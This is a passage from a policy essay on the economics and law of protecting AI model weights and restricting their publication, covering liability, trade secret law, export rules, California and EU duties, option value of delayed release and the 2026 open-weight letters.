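| Liability for all harm | $180 million | 2% | Developer, which also compensates victims |
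| Liability, but the developer can pay victims only $2,000 million | $90 million | 3.7% | Developer, and victims who go without compensation |
| Subsidy covering 90% of spending | $180 million | 2% | Government pays $162 million, developer $18 million |
| Shared research that makes spending twice as productive | $35 million | 4.5% | Developer, plus whoever funds the research |

Liability requires the least work from officials, because a developer that has to pay for all the harm faces the full $10,000 million loss and will choose the right budget by itself. A mandate requires a regulator to work out that budget, or a suitable standard, for each developer. But liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't compensate everyone. It also fails if nobody discovers the theft or if victims can't prove that a stolen model caused the damage, whereas a mandate applies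 before anything has gone wrong.

A subsidy has to be very large here because outsiders bear 90% of the loss. It also pays for security that the developer would have bought anyway. But it doesn't put the developer at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

Research into better security reduces the chance of theft, but a developer responds by spending less. If spending became twice as productive, the best budget for society would be about $131 million, but the developer would choose $35 million. Research therefore makes a mandate cheaper to meet but doesn't remove the need for one. Nevo still has a good reason to start with public research, since governments can decide later whether to require, reward or merely offer the resulting tools. Public research is also easier to agree on while people dispute how dangerous the models are.

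*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the businesses keep part of the benefit. A minimum safety standard raises the investment, but a strict one lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy also finds that making the supplier liable for accidents changes little, because the supplier and the businesses bargain over the price of access.

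Victims of a stolen model have no such contract with its developer. A bank that has never bought anything from the developer can't offer to pay more for better security. Liability could therefore matter much more for theft than in Tsoy's model, which covers everyday faults such as toxic answers or bad legal advice and excludes catastrophes.

### What trade secret law rewards

Trade secret law already gives developers a private reason to guard their weights. In the United States, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because it isn't generally known and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the lawyer Sarah Tishler, says that frontier weights comfortably qualify. A developer that neglects these measures could lose the right to sue over a theft.

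The leading discussion of how much precaution is reasonable is the appeals court's opinion in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a dispute over printing presses (published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property). Rockwell made newspaper presses and sold replacement parts. It kept the detailed drawings for these parts in a vault inside a restricted building. Its 200 engineers signed confidentiality agreements and had to sign drawings out, but they could make copies. Rockwell also gave copies to outside workshops that made parts for it or bid to do so, and it let them keep the drawings after they finished the job or lost the bid.

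Two former Rockwell employees went to work for a competitor, DEV. Rockwell had fired one of them after a guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant. During the lawsuit, Rockwell found 100 of its drawings at DEV, which said it had obtained them lawfully. The judge ruled for DEV without a trial, reasoning that Rockwell had guarded the drawings too loosely for them to count as trade secrets. By then, tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault.

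The appeals court disagreed. Judge Richard Posner explained that precautions are evidence. If the owner has guarded a secret well, a competitor who has it probably got it wrongfully. Spending on protection also suggests that the secret is valuable, and Posner asked why the courts should spend money protecting something that its owner hardly bothered to protect. An owner who has let a secret become public shouldn't receive damages from someone who could have obtained it legally.

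But precautions also make work harder. Posner wrote that if Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers might have had to share a single drawing, and Rockwell might have had to stop using outside workshops. He concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". The court sent the case back for trial because the answer depended on weighing costs against benefits, and people who knew the industry would have to estimate both.

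Posner's test is close to the inequality a developer uses to set its budget, but it would probably require more precautions from an AI developer than from Rockwell. Rockwell's engineers and workshops needed the drawings to do their jobs, but most people who use a model never need its weights. Keeping weights off laptops costs little and removes an obvious risk. A requirement to run models in a windowless building with no internet connection would be much harder to justify, because the company might lose its customers.

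Recent cases suggest that, at the start of a trade secret lawsuit, courts don't require much to show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret. In 2025, a federal appeals court allowed a claim over software code to proceed because the owner had required employees to sign confidentiality agreements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*. The court added that what counts as reasonable depends on the nature of the secret and its context. In January 2026, a court in California dismissed Rebecca Trinidad's claim that OpenAI had taken her methods for developing AI. She had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep them secret, and she had developed them by talking to ChatGPT, EACCNY reports.

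A company that takes reasonable precautions can still lose a trade secret case. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets, but a judge dismissed the claims because the alleged thefts implicated former xAI employees, not OpenAI itself (Courthouse News Service, *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft*). Employees who steal secrets can be prosecuted. In 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets and of economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison per count (JD Supra, *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*). Neither lawsuits nor prosecution does much to deter an intelligence officer working from abroad.

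The law is less clear about distillation. Studying a product one has bought is generally legal, and a distiller buys a model's answers. But Tishler points to a 2020 case in which a competitor's program collected 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could make the same argument about millions of questions from fake accounts. The argument would be weaker in one respect, because the quotes came directly from the company's database, while a model's answers don't reproduce its weights.

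Trade secret law can raise security to the level that courts consider reasonable, but it gives developers little reason to go beyond it. Suppose that reasonable measures cost $60 million in the Gordon–Loeb example, and that a developer that takes them can expect to recover 30% of its loss by suing. Its total expected cost is then $95 million, less than the $106 million it would face if it spent $43 million and had no right to sue. So it spends the $60 million, but no more, because the prospect of compensation makes each further precaution less valuable to it. The law also compensates only the owner's loss, so it does nothing about the $9,000 million of harm to outsiders.

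### Could better security do harm?

All these policies are based on the assumption that more security is better for society, at least up to a point. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this. It argues that if anyone could easily steal any model, nobody could gain much profit or power by training one, so only philanthropists would pay to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a strong incentive to race. On this view, each step towards better security makes racing more attractive.

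For example, suppose two countries, A and B, are racing to build the best model. Being the only one to have it is worth 100 to a country, both having it is worth 60 to each, and being without it is worth 0. The loser has an 80% chance of stealing the winner's model if security is weak and a 20% chance if security is strong. The table shows how much better off each country would be if it won the race than if it lost.

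| Strong security in | A's gain from winning | B's gain from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 20 | 20 |
| A only | 44 | 56 |
| Both countries | 80 | 80 |

When A improves its security, the gain from winning rises for both countries, but in this example it rises more for B. B can no longer count on stealing A's model if it loses, so losing becomes much worse for B. This result depends on the invented numbers. If sharing the model were worth only 30, A's incentive would rise more than B's. The effect also requires B to believe that A's security has improved.

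The post acknowledges that the argument has trouble explaining how companies behave today. If governments can already steal the leading models, then by this argument investors should see little point in funding them, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round. This may be partly because a government that copies a model for its spies doesn't take over the developer's sales. Better security may therefore change companies' incentives much less than those of governments, which care more about being ahead of each other.

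Theft can speed up a race too. A country with a secure lead of eight months could spend some of that time testing a dangerous model before using it. If a rival steals the model, the country loses its lead and risks falling behind if it takes time to test. The rival can also use the stolen model in its own research, so both sides then compete from a more advanced starting point. This argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to be careful rather than race at full speed anyway.

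A stolen model also reaches people who have no reason to keep its safeguards. *Hot Take* leaves misuse out of its main argument and accepts that misuse makes the case for security much stronger. But it suggests that poor security might also have a benefit, because companies may decide not to build a dangerous model if they expect thieves to misuse it. That seems optimistic, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders, and a company that ignores this harm when it sets its security budget will probably also ignore it when it decides what to build.

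Concentration of power is a more serious objection, and it is also an argument for publishing weights. Security alone gives nobody a lasting monopoly, since rivals can still do their own research or distill the model. The danger is greatest if a model can do AI research so well that its owner keeps pulling further ahead. Theft might then stop one government or company from gaining control over everyone else, but it would give the model to whoever is best at stealing, most likely another powerful state. Ordinary people would gain no say over either copy.

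Security can also limit the power of a model's legitimate holders. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing its rules on use. A developer that guards its weights only against outsiders leaves its own leaders free to misuse them. Strong controls on insiders reduce the risk of both theft and abuse by leaders, provided that those leaders can't switch the controls off.

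Whether better security helps or harms overall depends on how much it increases racing and on what thieves would do with the model. If it cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%, and a stolen model would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, it reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the extra racing adds more than one percentage point to the chance that the developers' own models cause an equally bad catastrophe, better security does more harm than good. Nobody has measured either effect. For a criminal gang that wants a model for building weapons, the racing effect should be close to zero, because the gang doesn't compete to develop models. The argument against security is strong mainly when the likely thief is a rival state about as careful as the owner, and the owner would otherwise gain a lead that nobody could close.

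## The public case for and against restricting the release of weights

Protecting model weights from theft takes a developer money and time, but it doesn't take the model away from authorized users. Keeping the weights unpublished denies them to everyone, including the people who would have downloaded them for harmless purposes, who are the majority. The main drawback of restricting publication is therefore losing the value of those harmless uses.

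### What people lose when weights stay private

Published weights make AI services cheaper because any company can run the model and sell access to it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, July 2026), an open letter from more than 270 companies and organisations, argued that businesses could then use efficient, specialised models for most work and pay for frontier models only when a problem needed one. But some of what customers save comes out of developers' profits, so the savings overstate what society would lose from a restriction.

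Suppose that a million customers value a task at $10 each, another million value it at $3, and any model costs $1 per task to run. If the weights are public, competition pushes the price down to about $1, and customers gain about $11 million in total. If a single developer controls the only model and has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $10. It makes $9 million, and the second group doesn't buy. Customers lose the $11 million, but $9 million of that goes to the developer, which may need some of it to pay for training. Society loses the other $2 million, which the second group would have gained.

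Customers who run their own copy of a model can also keep their data to themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models remain important for professional uses including the analysis of sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. Security testers may also want their own copy because a hosted model may refuse to help break into a system even when the system's owner has asked for the test.

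Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, whereas customers of hosted models can suddenly lose access, as many did in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it through no fault of their own. Digital Journal's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026) reports that the government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July.

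When a model's weights are published, outside researchers can inspect, retrain and attack it in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. Even research on guarding closed weights depends on this access, since the CloakLM team and Rinberg and colleagues both tested their defences on open-weight models.

Publishing weights also spreads control over AI among more companies. How much one developer's decision matters depends on what others publish. The public loses little from the withholding of one more model when a good substitute is already free. The supply of open models held up after Meta kept its new model closed in April 2026, according to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

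Much of the benefit also comes from models that are not at the frontier. If the letter's signatories are right that most everyday tasks don't need a frontier model, restricting only the few most capable models would leave most of the cheap services in place. The losses would fall mainly on researchers studying the newest models and on customers who need both the best model and their own copy of it.

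### Measuring the risk that publication adds

In 2023, President Biden ordered a study of the risks and benefits of publishing weights. NTIA reported the results in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments. The report covered large general-purpose models that can do seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do them. NTIA assessed their marginal risk, meaning the risk that publication adds beyond what people can already do.

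An evaluator using this approach starts with a specific harm, such as an attack on a power grid. The evaluator then compares the new open model with closed models, whose safeguards an attacker can sometimes evade, with existing technology such as search engines and smaller models, and with the open models that anyone can already download. The table gives an invented example.

| What the attacker can use | Chance of a successful attack in a year |
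|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 1.0% |
| The same, plus closed models | 1.2% |
| The same, plus open models already published | 1.3% |
| The same, plus the new open model | 1.5% |

An attacker who has the new model succeeds 1.5% of the time, but the model's marginal risk is only 0.2 percentage points. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, publication adds $20 million of expected harm a year. Withholding the weights is worthwhile if the lost uses are worth less than that each year. Only marginal uses count, which excludes a translation service that an older open model could run equally well.

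The method misleads anyone who treats a small increase as zero. Five releases that each add 0.2 percentage points would raise the annual chance of an attack from 1.3% to 2.3%, even if no single release looked alarming. Comparing each increase with the new model's marginal benefit avoids this mistake.

NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence about what models can do, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and change policy if a model crossed them. This evidence would include how long open models take to match leading closed ones. A long gap lets officials see what a new ability does while its developer can still withdraw it. NTIA admitted that, without better monitoring, the evidence might arrive only after somebody had built or published a dangerous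 model.

aicentral reports that that gap was about four months on Epoch AI's general index in June 2026, and somewhat longer for hacking. Officials using the gap as an early warning would have to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out in that time.

The government has since set up a voluntary review of AI models, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that it leaves out open-weight models. The review's framework was still unpublished in October 2026, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. If the review does exclude open models, its priorities are backwards. A check before release matters more for open models, because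 a developer can still correct or withdraw a closed model after a reviewer misses something.

### The export rule that exempted published weights

In January 2025, six months after NTIA's report, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of closed weights but not published ones. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Officials would refuse licences for most countries by default. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could hold such weights in most of the world without a licence if they took certain security measures.

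The Bureau justified this strictness by citing the damage a single leak could do. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could have all of the model's abilities permanently. Without the weights, an adversary would need thousands of advanced chips to train an equivalent model. The Bureau placed no new restrictions on access through an API, so foreign customers could still use the models.

It used training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It argued that controlling models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would be ineffective because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

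The Bureau decided that the benefits of published models outweighed the risks "for now". It pointed to small research groups working on safety and defences, and to small companies with expertise that the large developers lack. Many of the leading translation applications, for example, came from small companies using open-weight models. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model above its threshold, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones.

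The Bureau also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, on the marginal-risk reasoning that an adversary would have no reason to steal it.

Critics argued that the exemption for published models defeated the purpose of the rule. A developer would have needed a licence to install a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a Brazilian bank's servers, and could have expected a refusal. Without a licence, it could still have posted the model on a public website, where the bank, a terrorist group and the Chinese army could all download it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls open-source development an "escape hatch" and warns that countries outside the favoured group would have a reason to lean towards it. Each improvement in the best open model would also have freed more closed models from control.

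The exemption for weaker closed models holds up against this criticism, but the exemption for every future publication of weights is much harder to defend. The Bureau's evidence covered the open models that existed in January 2025, which were apparently all below its threshold, so it showed little about the first open model to exceed that threshold. The Bureau promised to keep monitoring the risks, but the rule did not require anyone to examine such a model before its developer published it.

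The rule was never tested in practice. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), no model then in existence met the threshold for controlled weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

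The Bureau formally removed the control on weights, along with most of the framework, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule concentrates on chips, requiring a licence for advanced ones going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Chips suit export controls better than weights do, because smugglers have to move each one physically. Khawam likewise argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

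### Legal duties to protect unpublished weights

California and the European Union regulate how developers protect closed weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must include a description of how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders.

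The California law doesn't prescribe a level of security, so a company could comply by promising protection against ordinary criminals and delivering it. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone may not have to be reported. The legislature justified the law by warning that careless development could lead to AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems.

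The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and for the buildings and machines that hold them. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply. Companies that sign it must decide which attackers their security should stop, and must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They also agree to keep a register of where they store weights, encrypt stored copies, limit which people and programs can read them, and have outsiders test the defences.

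The code's stated reason for these duties is the risk to society from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, whereas trade secret law protects the owner's commercial interest. The code also has an exemption much like the Bureau's, under which the security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

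A developer can end its duty to guard a model by publishing the model's weights. The EU limits this option by requiring developers of systemic-risk models to assess the dangers and reduce them to an acceptable level before release. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but lets them decide whether to release it.

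### Publishing now or waiting

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticises people who treat openness as a goal in itself before anyone has established how to publish powerful models safely. A developer that isn't sure whether a model is dangerous can postpone publication while it investigates. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so waiting preserves the choice of whether to publish, a benefit economists call option value.

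Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of b in each of two periods. There is a probability q that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes harm H. On average, publishing at once is worth

2b − qH

Suppose instead that the developer waits for one period and learns whether the model is dangerous. It then publishes only a safe model, and gets one period of benefit with probability 1 − q:

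(1 − q)b

Waiting is better if the second amount exceeds the first, which simplifies to

qH > (1 + q)b

The left side is the expected harm that waiting avoids. The right side is the benefit that waiting gives up, which is all of the first period's benefit and, if the model proves dangerous, the second period's as well. With b = 1 and q = 0.01, waiting is better if the harm exceeds 101. For a model that brings $10 million of benefit per period, the harm would have to exceed $1.01 billion.

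A developer that asked only whether publishing does more good than harm would publish at any H below 200. That would be a mistake when H is between 101 and 200, because waiting is then better than publishing at once, even though publishing at once is better than never publishing.

Waiting to release weights helps only if the developer learns something during the wait. If testing in that time detects some share of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, the best decision depends on the size of the harm and the share detected.

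| Dangerous models the test detects | Publish at once if H is | Wait and test if H is | Never publish if H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | below 101 | above 101 | – |
| 80% | below 126 | 126 to 496 | above 496 |
| Half or fewer | below 200 | – | above 200 |

If the test detects no more than half of the dangerous models, waiting is never the best choice. Waiting without a good test gives up the benefits of release in the meantime and leaves most of the uncertainty. A government that delays publication should therefore also fund research into testing.

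Waiting sacrifices much less of the benefit if the developer sells access through an API in the meantime. If hosted access is safe and supplies 80% of the benefit, waiting sacrifices only the other 20%. With a perfect test, the harm needed to justify waiting then falls from 101 to about 20. These figures depend on hosted access being safe, and people also misuse hosted models.

The answer changes if a rival is certain to publish an equally dangerous model. If the rival publishes at once, the harm happens whatever the developer does, so by waiting the developer only loses the additional benefit of its own model. If the rival publishes one period later, waiting only delays the harm, but the delay gives potential victims time to prepare. If that extra period lets them avoid a quarter of the harm, waiting is worthwhile when H exceeds 400.

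The argument that someone else will publish anyway is strong only when the developer is nearly sure of it. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of immediately publishing an equivalent model, in which case the developer's own model would add neither benefit nor harm. The decision then depends only on the cases in which the rival doesn't publish, so the threshold stays at 101. If the developer's model would still add a fifth of its usual benefit alongside the rival's, the threshold rises to 121. With that same benefit and a 90% chance that the rival publishes, it rises to 281.

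These thresholds apply only if whoever decides counts everyone's benefits and losses. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that developers alone decide whether to publish, with no shared standards to guide them. If a developer receives 30% of the benefit and bears 10% of the harm, it will wait only when H exceeds 303. A developer that gains little from publishing may also withhold a model that would have greatly benefited the public.

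### The open letters of 2026

The dispute over open weights became much sharper in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3. Its performance was close to that of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's letter, published on 24 July, was a response to this threat. Google and OpenAI signed it within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

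The signatories accept that publishing weights carries "real and distinct risks", partly because modified copies are difficult to trace. But they think a ban would make people less safe. Criminals already use advanced AI to break into computers, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can study and adapt. Closed models can also be stolen or fail in ways that outsiders don't see. If a whole economy depends on a few of them, each one becomes a single point of failure. In June, all users of two leading models lost access because of one letter from the government, which supports this last argument particularly well.

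Supporters of open weights also compare them with open-source software, which runs most of the internet. The comparison is weaker on safety than on competition. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, users who install the new version are protected, but a safer version of an AI model doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who keeps the old one. Programmers can also read source code line by line, whereas researchers still understand only part of what a model's weights do.

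Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He argued that a ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because those who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

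Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the worst such model might be one it trains in secret. His second concern is the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may pose more of this risk than closed ones, because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

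Mandatory testing is a moderate proposal, but it could still block some releases. If a model fails and its developer can't make it safe, the government has to forbid the release or the test has no effect. Amodei opposes banning open models as a category, which is consistent with blocking particular ones. He acknowledges that testing would also have to be global, including China, and thinks that might be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Until countries reach such an agreement, American tests wouldn't protect the public from models that companies elsewhere release.

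The two sides are therefore closer than their public dispute suggested. The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", and Amodei wants to use tests to decide which restrictions are needed. Some people and companies support both openness and caution. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a further letter of 28 July, in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it days after the company signed the letter in favour of open weights.

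Commercial interests explain only some of these positions, since OpenAI and Google signed even though they mainly sell closed models. Several of the underlying disagreements are about facts.

One question is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories use computer security as their example and Amodei uses biology, and both could be right. Suppose an open model lets attackers exploit a software flaw in ten days and lets the software's maker repair it in five. Customers who install the repair immediately are safe, but a hospital that takes 60 days to install it is exposed for 55. A new vaccine takes far longer than writing or installing a software repair, and Amodei says defending against an engineered virus would take several years at best. If developers can separate the two abilities, this would favour publishing models that are good at finding software flaws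 before publishing models that are good at designing viruses.

The two sides also disagree about whether openness makes it easier to develop safeguards. The signatories expect a broad community of researchers to find and repair weaknesses. Transformer reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Researchers may design better safeguards for the next model while other people strip them from this one. Amodei mentions research on training models in separate modules as a promising approach. If developers could leave dangerous abilities out of the published file, they would not have to rely on safeguards that users can remove.

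The last disagreement is over how long American restraint would delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Amodei believes that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation partly explains how it stays within a few months of the frontier. If he is right, chip controls and action against distillation would delay dangerous open models wherever their developers are. But aicentral reports that one frontier-class open-weight model has already achieved competitive results despite being trained without Nvidia hardware. If other developers can do the same, holding back American weights will delay the spread by a few months at most.
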